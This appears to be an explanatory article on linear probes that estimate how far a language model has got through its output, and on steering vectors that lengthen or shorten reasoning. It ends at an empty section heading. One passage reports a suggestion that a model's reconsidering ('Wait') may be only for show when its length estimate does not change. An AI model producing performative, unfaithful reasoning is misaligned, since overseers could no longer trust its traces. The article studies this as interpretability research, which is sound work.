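# Reading and steering a language model's progress through its own output

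## What it means for a model to be partway through its output

Progress estimation means inferring how far a language model has got through a piece of text while it is still writing. The model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and keeps no explicit count of how many are left. Since 2025, several research groups have found that a weighted sum of a model's internal activations recovers part of that information. Some have also shifted the activations in the direction set by those weights to make the output longer or shorter. The literature is small, dates mostly from 2025 and 2026, and is based on open models solving mathematics problems.

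### How the text comes out

A language model generates text in a loop. At each step, the network takes in the prompt and everything written so far and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the network draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text, and repeats. The loop ends when the program draws a special end-of-sequence token or when the text reaches a limit set by the operator. No variable in the loop stores an intended length. Because each token is drawn at random, the same prompt can produce 300 tokens on one run and 500 on the next.

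Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write in two stages. They first produce a reasoning trace, a long series of attempts and checks enclosed between an opening and a closing marker, and then write the answer. "The end" can therefore mean the end of the trace or the end of the whole response. *Overclocking LLM Reasoning* (Eisenstadt, Zimerman and Wolf, 2025) measures a token's position within the trace alone, whereas *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) counts down to the response's end-of-sequence token.

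The network represents each token as a vector of several thousand numbers, which passes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is called a hidden state. Each layer includes an attention step, which moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. The layer turns each token's hidden state into a key and a value, matches the current token against the earlier keys, and adds in a weighted mix of the earlier values. Keys and values don't change once computed, so the software stores them in a key-value cache and reuses them at every later step.

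### Probes and steering

A linear probe is a weighted sum of a hidden state's entries:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state, $w$ a vector of weights, $b$ a constant and $\hat{y}$ the prediction. To train the probe, a researcher runs the model on many problems, saves the hidden states, labels each with the true value of the quantity to be predicted, and picks the $w$ and $b$ that bring the predictions as close as possible to those values. Training the probe does not change the model. Researchers deliberately keep the probe this simple. Raaschou-Jensen, Fierro and Søgaard (2025), in *Real-Time Progress Prediction in Reasoning Language Models*, point out that a more expressive probe might do some of the computing itself, and its accuracy would then reveal less about the model. The technique is about a decade old. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from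 the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, list sentence length among the properties that early probing studies tried to extract.

Steering uses a vector the other way round, to change the hidden state:

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The steering strength $\alpha$ sets how far the state moves, and its sign sets the direction. Applying the probe to $h'$ instead of the original state changes the prediction by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$. This follows from algebra for any vector $w$, so evidence that steering works has to come from the text the model writes, not from the change in the probe's prediction.

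Merzouk and colleagues use the formula as it stands, while Eisenstadt and colleagues leave out the division by $\lVert w \rVert$, so an $\alpha$ of 8 in one paper and an $\alpha$ of 100 in the other are not on the same scale. The signs also differ. Pushing towards "more remaining" should lengthen an output, while pushing towards "further along" should shorten it.

The vector's effect also depends on where it is added. Eisenstadt and colleagues add it after the last attention step, so it doesn't change the key-value cache. Each addition can alter the next token directly, but it can affect later tokens only through the tokens the model writes in between. Merzouk and colleagues add theirs at a lower layer, so it also changes the keys and values that the layers above compute and store, which later tokens use.

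### Information a model has and information it uses

A working probe shows that the hidden state contains the information, but it doesn't show that the model relies on it. The residual stream carries whatever the earlier layers added, and the later layers may not use all of it.

Experiments have also found this gap for other kinds of information. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct answer in 74% of trials where the model had just given a wrong one. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a recurrent network that works on Sudoku and maze puzzles. Deleting the directions that probes had found changed the network's behaviour about as little as deleting random directions did.

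Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, broke the direction of a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, into thousands of smaller features. Deleting features that were important to both the probe and the model's output flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting features that were important mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. So a probe's direction can affect the model's answers even though many of the features the probe weighs most heavily have little effect.

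Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, swapping in middle-layer states from a different run changed the count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those states.

A probe can predict progress accurately even if the model doesn't use the information the probe reads, and the two steering studies disagree about what would show that the model does use it. Eisenstadt and colleagues hold that if moving the model's state along the probe's direction changes how long it thinks, the model must be using the information there. Merzouk and colleagues argue that steering shows only that the direction can control length, and that only removing or replacing the natural activity along it could show that the model uses it when nobody intervenes. This stricter view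 seems right, because an added vector might shorten the trace simply by raising the probability of the marker that ends it, even in a model that had never tracked its position.

### Three quantities called progress

Suppose a model has written $k$ tokens of an output that will be $N$ tokens long. Its relative position is $k/N$, a number between 0 and 1, and its remaining length is $N - k$ tokens. People also use "progress" to mean how much of the problem the model has solved, which has no agreed unit.

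If the current token position $k$ is known, relative position $p$ can be converted to remaining length, which is $k(1-p)/p$, and back. However, equal errors in relative position don't produce equal errors in remaining length. At token 600, a relative position of 0.5 means 600 tokens remain, 0.4 means 900 and 0.6 means 400, so an error of 0.1 changes the remaining length by 300 tokens in one direction and 200 in the other. At token 60, these changes would be a tenth as large. A probe can therefore score well on one measure and be mediocre on the other.

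The fraction of its output that a model has written can differ from the fraction of the problem it has solved. Eisenstadt and colleagues print a trace in which a 32-billion-parameter relative of DeepSeek-R1 is asked how many ways eight people can sit at a round table if three of them want to sit together. Treating the three as one block gives six units, which fit round the table in 5! ways, and the block has 3! internal orders, so the answer is 720. The model thought of the block but then doubted it, repeatedly writing "Wait", and made little further progress as it passed 2,048 tokens without settling on an answer. A trace could also spend nine tenths of its length on a wrong approach and solve the problem in the last few lines.

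All three probe studies mentioned so far take their training labels from token counts, because counting tokens is easier than measuring how much of a problem the model has solved. A probe that predicts these labels well has learned something about length, and Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues warn that it may reflect little more than the current token count and the usual length of a trace.

Both $k/N$ and $N - k$ depend on $N$, which does not exist until the output ends, so researchers can label tokens only afterward. An output cut off by the length limit never gets labels. The round-table trace was cut off at 2,048 tokens, so none of its tokens has a relative position. Merzouk and colleagues stopped every generation at 1,024 tokens and threw out those that had not finished. With Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, this removed less than half a percent of the answers to grade-school problems,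 but between 31% and 37.5% on a dataset of long reasoning problems.

### One prefix, three endings

There is a deeper difficulty than having to wait for $N$. At the moment when one would like the estimate, there may be no single $N$ to estimate. Say a model has written 600 tokens, and from exactly this point three continuations are equally likely:

| Tokens still to come | Final length | Relative position at token 600 |
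|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 0.75 |
| 600 | 1,200 | 0.50 |
| 1,800 | 2,400 | 0.25 |

The hidden state at token 600 is the same in every row because it depends only on the text up to that point, so no probe can give three different answers from it. At best, a probe can predict some kind of average, and different kinds of average give different values.

The mean of the three relative positions is 0.50. But one could also average the remainders first, which gives 2,600 / 3, or about 867 tokens, and then work out 600 / (600 + 867), which is 0.41. The long continuation is responsible for the gap. It pulls the mean remainder up a great deal, while it can pull a ratio down only towards zero. (In general $k/(k+r)$ is a convex function of the remainder $r$, so by Jensen's inequality the mean of the ratios is never smaller than the ratio at the mean remainder.)

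The choice of training error affects which average a probe learns. Squared error favours the mean, which is 867 remaining tokens in this example, while absolute error favours the median, which is 600. Merzouk and colleagues train their probes on squared error but report absolute error, which is common. In this example, doing so would make the reported error larger, because a constant guess of 867 is off by 622 tokens on average, compared with 533 for a guess of 600.

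Even that better guess is off by 533 tokens, or 0.17 in relative position, and improving the probe cannot reduce this error. The error in this example is larger than average. When Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues sampled eight continuations from each of many partial traces, the average deviation was between 0.027 and 0.065, depending on the model.

### The definition's origin in search

The ratio with the remainder in its denominator comes from an older field. Heuristic search algorithms solve problems such as sliding-tile puzzles by generating one possible state after another (each is a "node") until they find a path to the goal, and it is hard to know beforehand how many nodes that will take. Thayer, Stern and Lelis (2012), in *Are We There Yet?*, defined search progress as

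$$\text{Prog}^* = \frac{\text{Gen}}{\text{Gen} + \text{Rem}^*}$$

where Gen is the number of nodes generated so far and Rem* the number still to be generated. Gen is easy to read off while the search runs, and Rem* usually isn't known until it stops. Sudry and Karpas (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Search Progress Using Sequence of States*, restated the definition in nodes expanded, meaning nodes whose successors the algorithm has worked out. A search that has expanded 1,000 of an eventual 10,000 nodes is at 0.1.

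This measures effort spent, which can differ from closeness to the goal in both search and reasoning. Thayer and colleagues built an example with a single path of ten steps and a faulty distance estimate. After the first step, the estimate puts the goal one step away when it is really nine. One of their progress estimators divides the distance covered so far by the estimated total distance, so it puts the search at one half when about a tenth of the work is done. Search algorithms come with a distance estimate, though it is sometimes wrong, whereas a language model's reasoning has no ready-made estimate.

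Learning from examples didn't make the problem easy either. Sudry and Karpas trained a neural network on the sequence of expanded nodes. It was more accurate than the earlier formulas on average, but its typical error was still around 24 or 25 percentage points on types of planning problem absent from its training.

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues carried the definition over to language models, with tokens in place of nodes:

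$$\text{Progress} = \frac{k}{k + \mathbb{E}[|\tau|]}$$

Here $\tau$ is a continuation of the partial trace, $|\tau|$ is its length, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the continuations the model might produce. The average is new, and it is needed because a model that samples its tokens has many possible continuations, while a search algorithm that makes no random choices has only one on a given problem. Since the average can't be computed exactly, the length of one sampled continuation is used instead, which reduces the formula to $k/N$ for that continuation. In the example above, the formula with the exact average gives 0.41, while the substitute gives 0.50 when averaged over the three endings.

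### Why people want the estimate

The oldest reason to track a model's progress is to show users a progress bar. Thayer and colleagues cite work from 1985 on how much users value one during long tasks. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues display a bar that fills while a model reasons, as do Eisenstadt and colleagues. Relative position is the natural quantity for such a bar to show.

Companies that serve models to many users care about remaining length instead. Their servers handle requests in batches, and a batch that mixes short answers with one very long answer uses the hardware inefficiently. Researchers have worked on predicting output length for this purpose since at least 2023, mostly with predictors more complex than a weighted sum.

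Eisenstadt and colleagues target needless reasoning like that in the round-table example, which takes time and can lead to a worse answer. Deciding which reasoning is needless requires knowing how much of the problem the model has solved, the only one of the three quantities that can't be computed from a token count. They steer along relative position instead, then check whether the answers are still correct.

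Merzouk and colleagues ask, with safety in mind, whether a model settles on a course of action before it starts to write or changes course along the way. They cite an earlier finding that a model writing verse picks its rhyme word before it starts the line. Nobody can observe such planning directly, so they use remaining length as a proxy. They suggest that if a model writes "Wait" and the estimate of remaining length doesn't rise, the reconsidering may be only for show. The proxy is loose, since a model could replace a wrong method with a right one of the same length, and the estimate need not change.

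## Linear probes that read position from hidden states

A server that handles requests to a language model in order of arrival can leave many short requests waiting behind a long one. Working first on the answer with the fewest tokens left shortens the average wait, but requires an estimate of the remaining length of every answer in progress. Early predictors estimated this length from the prompt, often with a second, smaller language model. Shahout, Malach and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Stop Me Now*, instead estimated it from the hidden states of the model writing the answer, and revised the estimate after every token.

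They ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and saved the hidden states at all 32 layers. They split the range from 0 to 512 remaining tokens into ten equal bins and trained a small network on each layer to predict the correct bin. Layers 10 to 15 gave the most accurate predictions, so they gathered more than seven million training examples from those layers and built the final system on layer 11. The network has a nonlinear step between its two sets of weights, which makes it more powerful than a linear probe, but it adds only about 0.03% to the model's computation.

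The network's output varies a lot from one token to the next, so the system smooths it. It keeps a probability $q(i)$ for each bin $i$ and updates it at every token from the network's new output $p(i)$:

$$q_t(i) \propto \left[\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{s}\right) q_{t-1}(i) + \tfrac{1}{s}\, q_{t-1}(i+1)\right] p_t(i)$$

Here $s$ is the width of a bin, about 51 tokens. The bracket accounts for the token just written. If the remaining length is equally likely to lie anywhere in its bin, there is a 1 in 51 chance that one more token moves it into the bin below. Multiplying by $p_t$ then gives more weight to the bins that are more likely given the new hidden state. The update treats each output as independent evidence, but neighbouring hidden states depend on nearly the same text, so the probabilities can become too concentrated in a few bins.

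The smoothed predictions had a mean absolute error 2.66 times lower than predictions made from the prompt by BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The smoothed predictions use both the larger model's hidden states and the part of the answer already written, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

According to Merzouk and colleagues, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) came closer to the later probes by directly predicting the number of remaining tokens at every position, for three models with seven or eight billion parameters. They used a multilayer network and a second predictor that treated the model's layers as a graph. Merzouk and colleagues object that raw errors on one dataset, without simple baselines, can't show whether a predictor has learned more than the typical output lengths in that dataset. Both predictors were also nonlinear, which doesn't matter for scheduling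 but makes it harder to tell what the hidden state itself contains. The next three studies use linear probes.

### Regression on relative position

Eisenstadt and colleagues used two reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training existing open models on DeepSeek-R1's outputs: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They sampled 30 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and 30 from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each model wrote five answers to every problem. From each trace that reached its end marker, they saved the last layer's hidden state $h$ at every token and labelled it with the token's relative position $p$. They then chose the weights $\theta$ that minimise

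$$\sum_{(h,\,p)} (\theta \cdot h - p)^2$$

which is the linear probe described earlier without its constant term. About 80% of the problems went into training and the rest into testing, with all five answers to a problem on the same side of the split. This rule matters because answers to the same problem share much of their content. It also leaves only about six problems in each test set.

They chose the last layer partly because every other layer has contributed to the residual stream by then, and partly because they planned to steer there. They report no results for other layers.

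The paper shows the probe's errors only in charts and describes them as low. A squared error on a scale from 0 to 1 is always a small number, so it needs a yardstick. The labels in any trace are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, however long the trace is, and a predictor that ignored the hidden state and always guessed 0.5 would have a mean squared error of

$$\int_0^1 \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2 dp = \tfrac{1}{12} \approx 0.083$$

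Always guessing the midpoint of the trace would be off by 0.25 on average. A probe with a mean squared error of 0.02 would cut the squared error by about three quarters, but it would still typically be off by about 0.14, or a seventh of the trace.

A two-layer network did no better than the linear probe. This is what one would expect if the information lies along a single direction, but the test is a weak one. With about 24 training problems for each model and dataset, a more flexible predictor had little variety from which to learn anything that would carry over to new problems. (For the later steering experiments, they trained on 80 MATH-500 problems.)

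Single predictions are noisy, so Eisenstadt and colleagues smoothed them by averaging each new prediction with earlier ones, giving older predictions less weight. They then replaced this fixed rule with a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that processes the hidden states in order and keeps a memory of earlier ones. The GRU had lower error than the linear probe on both problem sets, and its predictions rose more steadily.

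The GRU makes a better progress bar, but it is weaker evidence of what a hidden state contains. A network that receives the tokens in order can learn to count them, so the GRU could combine its own count with information from the hidden states. It is also far larger than the linear probe, which has 4,096 weights. If the GRU's input and memory are each the size of the 8-billion-parameter model's hidden state (4,096 entries), it has about 100 million.

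The comparison on GSM8K also tested transfer, because both predictors had trained only on MATH-500. Eisenstadt and colleagues report that performance fell slightly. Easier problems tend to produce shorter traces, and a probe that relied only on the current token count would predict values that are too low on traces shorter than those in training. The small loss is therefore some evidence that the predictors use more than the count, although both problem sets consist of school mathematics. Eisenstadt and colleagues also changed the instruction on one counting problem from "Think carefully and slowly" to requests for a concise answer, and found that the linear probe still followed the trace under all four wordings.

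### Classification into ten buckets

Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues used far more data. They took 22,657 questions for training and 2,518 for testing from OpenR1-Math, a public set of mathematics problems. Three small models each wrote one reasoning trace per question. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B are general reasoning models from Alibaba with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters, and DeepScaleR-1.5B is a mathematics model with 1.5 billion. The main results exclude traces longer than 16,000 tokens, which make up about a quarter of Qwen3-4B's test traces and between 2% and 5% of the other models'. The probes do worse on these longer traces.

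Each token's label is the tenth of the trace in which it falls. The probe computes one weighted sum per bucket and converts the ten sums into probabilities:

$$P(q \mid h) = \frac{e^{\,w_q \cdot h + b_q}}{\sum_{r=1}^{10} e^{\,w_r \cdot h + b_r}}$$

Training minimises cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gives to the correct bucket. The loss is the same whether the remaining probability falls on a neighbouring bucket or at the far end of the trace. However, the probe can spread its probability over several buckets, which represents a prefix with several possible endings better than a single number does.

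The ten buckets are almost equally common, so random guessing is right 10% of the time. Always choosing one of the two middle buckets would be wrong by 2.5 buckets on average. The probes did clearly better on both measures at all three depths:

| Depth of the layer in the network | DeepScaleR-1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% | 28.5% correct, off by 1.75 buckets | 28.1%, 1.54 | 32.0%, 1.32 |
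| 57% | 30.7%, 1.57 | 30.1%, 1.43 | 35.9%, 1.09 |
| 86% | 29.0%, 1.70 | 27.7%, 1.64 | 31.8%, 1.33 |

Accuracy understates how well the probes work, because it counts an estimate just across a bucket boundary as completely wrong. When the best probe chose the wrong bucket, it was off by 1.7 buckets on average. The probes were most certain near the beginning and end of a trace, plausibly because models often start by restating the problem and finish by announcing an answer. The text in the middle has fewer cues to its position.

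Random sampling explains only part of the probes' error. The deviation between sampled continuations, given earlier, was lowest for Qwen3-4B (0.027) and highest for Qwen3-0.6B (0.065). The best probes' errors for these two models correspond to roughly 0.11 and 0.14. The comparison is rough because the continuations came from a different set of problems and rounding to buckets adds some error. Still, the probe for Qwen3-4B seems to have more room for improvement, even though it is the more accurate of the two.

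Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues also gave the probe information about the question by adding the hidden states of the last two tokens before the model's reply. Accuracy fell slightly in all nine combinations of model and layer. They think this suggests that the current hidden state already contains most of the relevant information. However, a linear probe can use the added states only to shift each bucket's score by a fixed amount throughout a trace. It can't divide the current token count by a length forecast from the question, which is the natural way to use such a forecast. The result therefore doesn't show that the question's hidden states contain little information about length.

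The same study fine-tuned the models to write progress percentages into their own reasoning, but linear probes on the unchanged models were sometimes more accurate. On shorter traces from three other mathematics benchmarks, the best probe for DeepScaleR-1.5B was off by 15.7 percentage points, while the fine-tuned model was off by 26.7 at the same tokens. For Qwen3-0.6B, the errors were 19.2 and 20.9. A second version of the training hid some of the earlier percentages from the model so that it couldn't simply extrapolate from them. With Qwen3-4B, this version had an error of 14.4 points on the shorter traces, lower than any of the probes.

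### Length predicted from the prompt

Merzouk and colleagues predict how many tokens remain in the output. Their main models are the instruction-following versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Olmo-3-7B and Mistral-7B, which write ordinary answers without a separate reasoning trace. Five of their seven datasets contain natural-language questions: GSM8K, the larger MATH collection, the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the long reasoning problems of OpenThoughts-1k and the factual questions of TriviaQA. The other two, Count and Countdown, ask the model to count up or down between 0 and a number $n$ no larger than 300, so the prompt fixes the length. The researchers tested 20 combinations of model and dataset, all except Mistral on TriviaQA.

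They join the hidden states from all layers into one vector, which for Llama-3.1-8B has about 135,000 entries, and compare four ways of predicting length. The constant median ignores the vector and predicts the median remaining length in the test data at every token. The prompt-end probe predicts the length of the whole answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. The countdown starts from that prediction and subtracts one for each token written. The per-token probe makes a new prediction from the hidden state at every token. It doesn't receive the token count, and nothing forces its predictions to fall as the answer goes on.

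They illustrate the difference with an invented four-token answer. If the prompt-end probe's prediction is too high, the countdown might run 9, 8, 7, 6 when the true values are 4, 3, 2, 1. It falls at the right rate but stays five tokens too high. The per-token probe might give 6, 3, 4, 1, which is erratic but off by only one token on average.

The prompt-end probe beat the constant median in all 20 combinations. On the natural-language datasets, its error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the median's. For Llama on GSM8K, it was off by 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for the median. The gains were much larger on the counting tasks, such as 5.3 tokens against 150.2 for Llama on Countdown, but they are less informative because the prompt states the number that determines the length. The test prompts are also the same as the training prompts, since both sets contain one answer for every $n$ from 0 to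 300.

Part of the gain on GSM8K doesn't require hidden states. Merzouk and colleagues fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights, to the prompt's length and words. Its error was 50.5 tokens, which achieves half of the probe's improvement. Longer questions and certain words go with longer answers, and the probe may be using some of the same clues.

The probe's remaining error of 42.3 tokens is close to the lowest that any predictor could achieve from the prompt. Answers to the same prompt vary randomly in length, so Merzouk and colleagues estimated this limit by sampling ten answers to each GSM8K problem and using the median length of nine to predict the length of the tenth. The average error was 34.8 tokens. Using the median of all ten, including the answer being predicted, reduced it to 30.0. The true limit lies between these two figures, so the probe's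 error is 1.22 to 1.41 times the limit.

Shi, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fundamental Limits of Prefill-Based Decoding Length Prediction*, derive this kind of limit in general. They argue that a long answer consists of many segments, such as sentences or list items, and that the model in effect has a chance to stop after each one. Many small random decisions add up to a roughly normal distribution of lengths. If its standard deviation for a given prompt is $\sigma$, no prediction made from the prompt can have an expected absolute error below

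$$\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.8\,\sigma$$

To check this, they sampled 200 answers from Qwen3-32B to each of 300 prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The answers averaged 908 tokens and $\sigma$ averaged 162, which puts the floor at about 130 tokens. The lengths weren't exactly normally distributed, but the measured average deviation was within 2% of the formula's value. Several predictors, from a simple multilayer network to a mixture of specialised networks, had similar errors near the floor.

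The floor applies only to predictions made before the answer starts. As the model writes, its random choices become part of the text and rule out some of the possible endings. Any large improvement over the estimate made at the end of the prompt therefore has to come from hidden states later in the answer.

### Remaining length during the answer

The per-token probe tests whether those later states help. These are the mean absolute errors for Llama-3.1-8B, in tokens:

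| Dataset | Constant median | Countdown | Per-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 70.2 | 44.0 | 36.6 |
| MATH | 151.2 | 123.3 | 109.9 |
| MMLU-Pro | 172.5 | 123.3 | 123.6 |
| OpenThoughts-1k | 187.8 | 129.1 | 131.5 |
| TriviaQA | 61.1 | 60.9 | 50.1 |
| Count | 117.8 | 29.8 | 34.4 |
| Countdown | 117.8 | 4.8 | 4.4 |

Across the three models, the per-token probe beat the constant median in all 20 combinations. The median is a weak baseline because it uses neither the prompt nor the current position. The countdown uses both, and the probe beat it by more than one token in 13 combinations, including all six for Mistral. The two methods were within a token of each other in two combinations, and the countdown was better by more than a token in the other five: Count and OpenThoughts-1k with both Llama and Olmo, and MMLU-Pro with Olmo.

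When the per-token probe wins, the later hidden states must contain information that the prompt-end estimate and the token count together do not provide. The clearest example is Llama on TriviaQA, where counting down from the prompt-end estimate was almost useless but the per-token probe removed 18% of the median's error. A win for the countdown is harder to interpret. The countdown receives the exact token count, while the probe has to recover position from the hidden state, so the probe can lose even if the later states contain new information about the ending. A probe given both the hidden state and the token count would be a fairer test, but Merzouk and colleagues do not report one.

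As a control, Merzouk and colleagues trained a probe of the same kind on Llama's GSM8K answers after randomly shuffling the remaining lengths among the tokens of each answer. This probe could still learn which answers were long, but not where a token was in an answer. Its error was 67.6 tokens, barely better than the median's 70.2, while a probe trained on the correct labels in the same run reached 34.5. Nearly all of the per-token probe's advantage on GSM8K therefore comes from tracking position within an answer, and very little comes from predicting which answers will be longer.

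They also repeated the GSM8K experiment with Qwen3-32B, a model about four times as large as the main three. The per-token probe was off by 32.8 tokens and the median by 85.8, a ratio of 0.38 compared with 0.52 for Llama. The prompt-end probe's error was 0.71 of the median's, close to Llama's 0.72. They trained these probes only once, and the models come from different families, so they don't treat the lower per-token ratio as evidence that larger models encode length more accurately. The results do show that the signal isn't limited to models with seven or eight billion parameters.

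### Transfer to other datasets

A probe that had only learned the usual lengths in its training data should fail on data with different lengths. To test this, Merzouk and colleagues trained the per-token probe on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another. They counted the transfer as a success if the probe's error was lower than the error from always predicting the new dataset's median. This is a fairly strict standard, because the median is computed from the new data, which the probe was not trained on.

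Probes trained on natural-language datasets succeeded in 29 of 44 transfers. Probes trained on the counting tasks succeeded in 2 of 28, both times from Count to Countdown. Of the transfers between the two kinds of dataset, 10 of 18 from natural language to counting succeeded, but none of the 22 from counting to natural language did. With Llama, for example, a probe trained on OpenThoughts-1k was off by 100 tokens on Count, compared with 118 for predicting the median. A probe trained on Count was off by 229 tokens on MMLU-Pro, compared with 172 for predicting the median.

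Merzouk and colleagues suggest that the counting tasks allow a shortcut. A single number in the prompt determines the length, so the probe can use any direction that tracks that number, and that direction may be unrelated to length in other text. Natural questions vary more, which rules out many such shortcuts. The counting tasks also have less training data, with 301 answers each compared with 7,473 for GSM8K. Data size can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenThoughts-1k has only 800 training answers, even before unfinished ones are removed, and its probes transfer much better.

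Transfer was uneven even between natural-language datasets. GSM8K was the hardest target, with only two successes in six attempts. Llama's probe from OpenThoughts-1k had a mean absolute error of 108 tokens there, compared with 70 for the median. GSM8K answers are much shorter than those in OpenThoughts-1k, so the probe may consistently predict too many tokens. Subtracting a constant could correct this, but mean absolute error doesn't distinguish such an offset from a probe direction that doesn't track length at all.

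Relative position avoids part of this problem because its labels run from 0 to 1 in every dataset. This may help explain why Eisenstadt and colleagues saw only a slight loss when they moved from MATH-500 to GSM8K. But they tested only one pair of mathematics datasets, in one direction, and the wider set of transfers suggests that results like this depend heavily on which datasets are paired.

### Which layers carry the signal

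The layer that works best varies between studies, but early layers generally do worse than middle ones. Shahout and colleagues found the lowest errors about a third of the way through Llama-3-8B. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues found that the layer just past the middle was the most accurate in all three models they tested, though it beat the late layer by only two to four percentage points.

Merzouk and colleagues trained a separate per-token probe on each layer of Qwen3-4B, using GSM8K. Error fell mainly through the middle third of the network, then levelled off at around 80 tokens. A probe on all layers together did better than one on any single layer. The probe at the bottom of the network, where the vector represents only the current token, did much worse than the combined probe, so the signal doesn't come from the token's identity alone. Eisenstadt and colleagues used the last layer,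 which by these results is a reasonable choice but probably not the best one for prediction.

Partway through an answer, a probe can draw on two kinds of information: how much the model has already written and how much is likely to follow. In *LARFT*, a study of how to train models to follow length instructions, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) separated the two by probing the first generated token, when nearly all of the answer is still to come, and the last, when it has all been written. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer 100 prompts in Chinese and English that asked for between 128 and 512 words. At each of the model's 28 layers, they fitted one ridge regression to the hidden state at the first token and another to the hidden state at the last, both to predict the actual length of the answer. They measured success by the correlation between predicted and actual lengths.

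At the first token, the correlation was negligible in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 10. At the last token, it was already high at layer 2 and stayed high after that. The same pattern appeared in the original model and in two versions trained to follow length instructions more closely.

Zhang and colleagues interpret the first result as planning and the second as awareness of what the model has written. The experiment doesn't establish planning, because every prompt stated a target length. A probe at the first token could do well by recovering the requested number, even if the model had made no plan of its own. The sample of 100 answers is also small relative to the several thousand entries in each hidden state, although they tested each regression only on held-out answers.

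The result at the last token is easier to explain, because the whole answer is already in the context and the probe only has to recover its length. That information is available after only two layers, so a relative-position probe can easily use the number of tokens written so far.

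## What the probes may be reading instead of progress

A progress probe can be accurate without reading anything about how the work is going. Zhang and colleagues found that the hidden state appears to carry the number of tokens written so far, and a probe could do fairly well by comparing that number with the length of a typical trace. It could also rely on words that tend to appear near the start or the end. Some of the remaining error is due to chance, and leaving out unfinished outputs may make the probes look more accurate than they are.

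### Token count and typical length

Anyone who knows the average length of a trace can estimate relative position by dividing the current token count by that average and capping the result at 1. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues computed several length baselines of this kind on traces from three sets of competition problems, MATH-500, AMC23 and OlympiadBench. They took the averages from the same traces they were testing, so the baselines use information that a progress bar in real use would not have.

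On traces of up to 16,000 tokens, estimating progress by dividing a token's position by the mean trace length for its problem set was off by 18.5 percentage points for DeepScaleR-1.5B and 23.7 for Qwen3-0.6B. The best probes were off by 15.7 and 19.2, while always answering 50% would be off by about 25. Each model had six probes, covering three layers with and without the question's hidden states. All six DeepScaleR probes beat the mean-length baseline, but three of the Qwen3-0.6B probes did worse than it, which supports Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues' warning about length.

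Some results are hard to explain by counting alone. A probe that only counted tokens would make the same prediction at token 1,000 of every trace, although that token is halfway through a 2,000-token trace and a tenth of the way through a 10,000-token one. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues grouped DeepScaleR's test traces by length and report that the average prediction in each group stayed close to the true position, so the probe must somehow distinguish short traces from long ones. It might do this by detecting how hard the problem is, which could already show in the first lines.

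The countdown that Merzouk and colleagues used is a stronger length baseline because it starts from a separate forecast for each prompt. Their per-token probe still beat it in most of their tests. Eisenstadt and colleagues report no length baseline. Their probe's error stays low for traces of different lengths, which would not be true of a probe that only counted tokens, but each of their test sets covers only about six problems.

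The hardest test of the counting explanation uses traces longer than any in the training data. Raaschou-Jensen and colleagues kept all traces above 16,000 tokens out of training and tested the probes on them separately. These are the results for the middle layer:

| Model | Up to 16,000 tokens | Above 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 30.7% correct, off by 1.57 buckets | 13.1%, 2.95 |
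| Qwen3-0.6B | 30.1%, 1.43 | 25.2%, 1.60 |
| Qwen3-4B | 35.9%, 1.09 | 21.2%, 2.02 |

The six DeepScaleR probes were off by between 2.83 and 3.00 buckets on the long traces. A predictor that ignored the trace and always chose the fifth bucket would be off by

$$\frac{4+3+2+1+0+1+2+3+4+5}{10} = 2.5$$

buckets on average, so every one of these probes did worse than a constant guess.

Counting would produce this kind of failure. Suppose a probe has learned that traces are typically $m$ tokens long, and it meets one of length $N$, which is longer. Its prediction $k/m$ rises too fast, reaches 1 at token $m$ and stays there. With $p = k/N$ as the true relative position, the average error over the trace is

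$$\int_0^{m/N}\left(\frac{N}{m}-1\right)p\,dp + \int_{m/N}^{1}(1-p)\,dp = \frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{m}{N}\right)$$

With a typical length of 8,000 tokens and a trace of 20,000, this gives 0.30, or three buckets, about the same as DeepScaleR's error.

The counting explanation fits Qwen3-0.6B less well. A probe that only counted tokens would need a typical trace length of nearly 11,000 tokens to be off by only 1.6 buckets on a 16,000-token trace. That seems too high, since fewer than 2% of the model's test traces are longer than 16,000 tokens. Qwen3-0.6B's probe may therefore use something that still works on long traces, while DeepScaleR's may do little more than count tokens.

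### Words that signal hesitation

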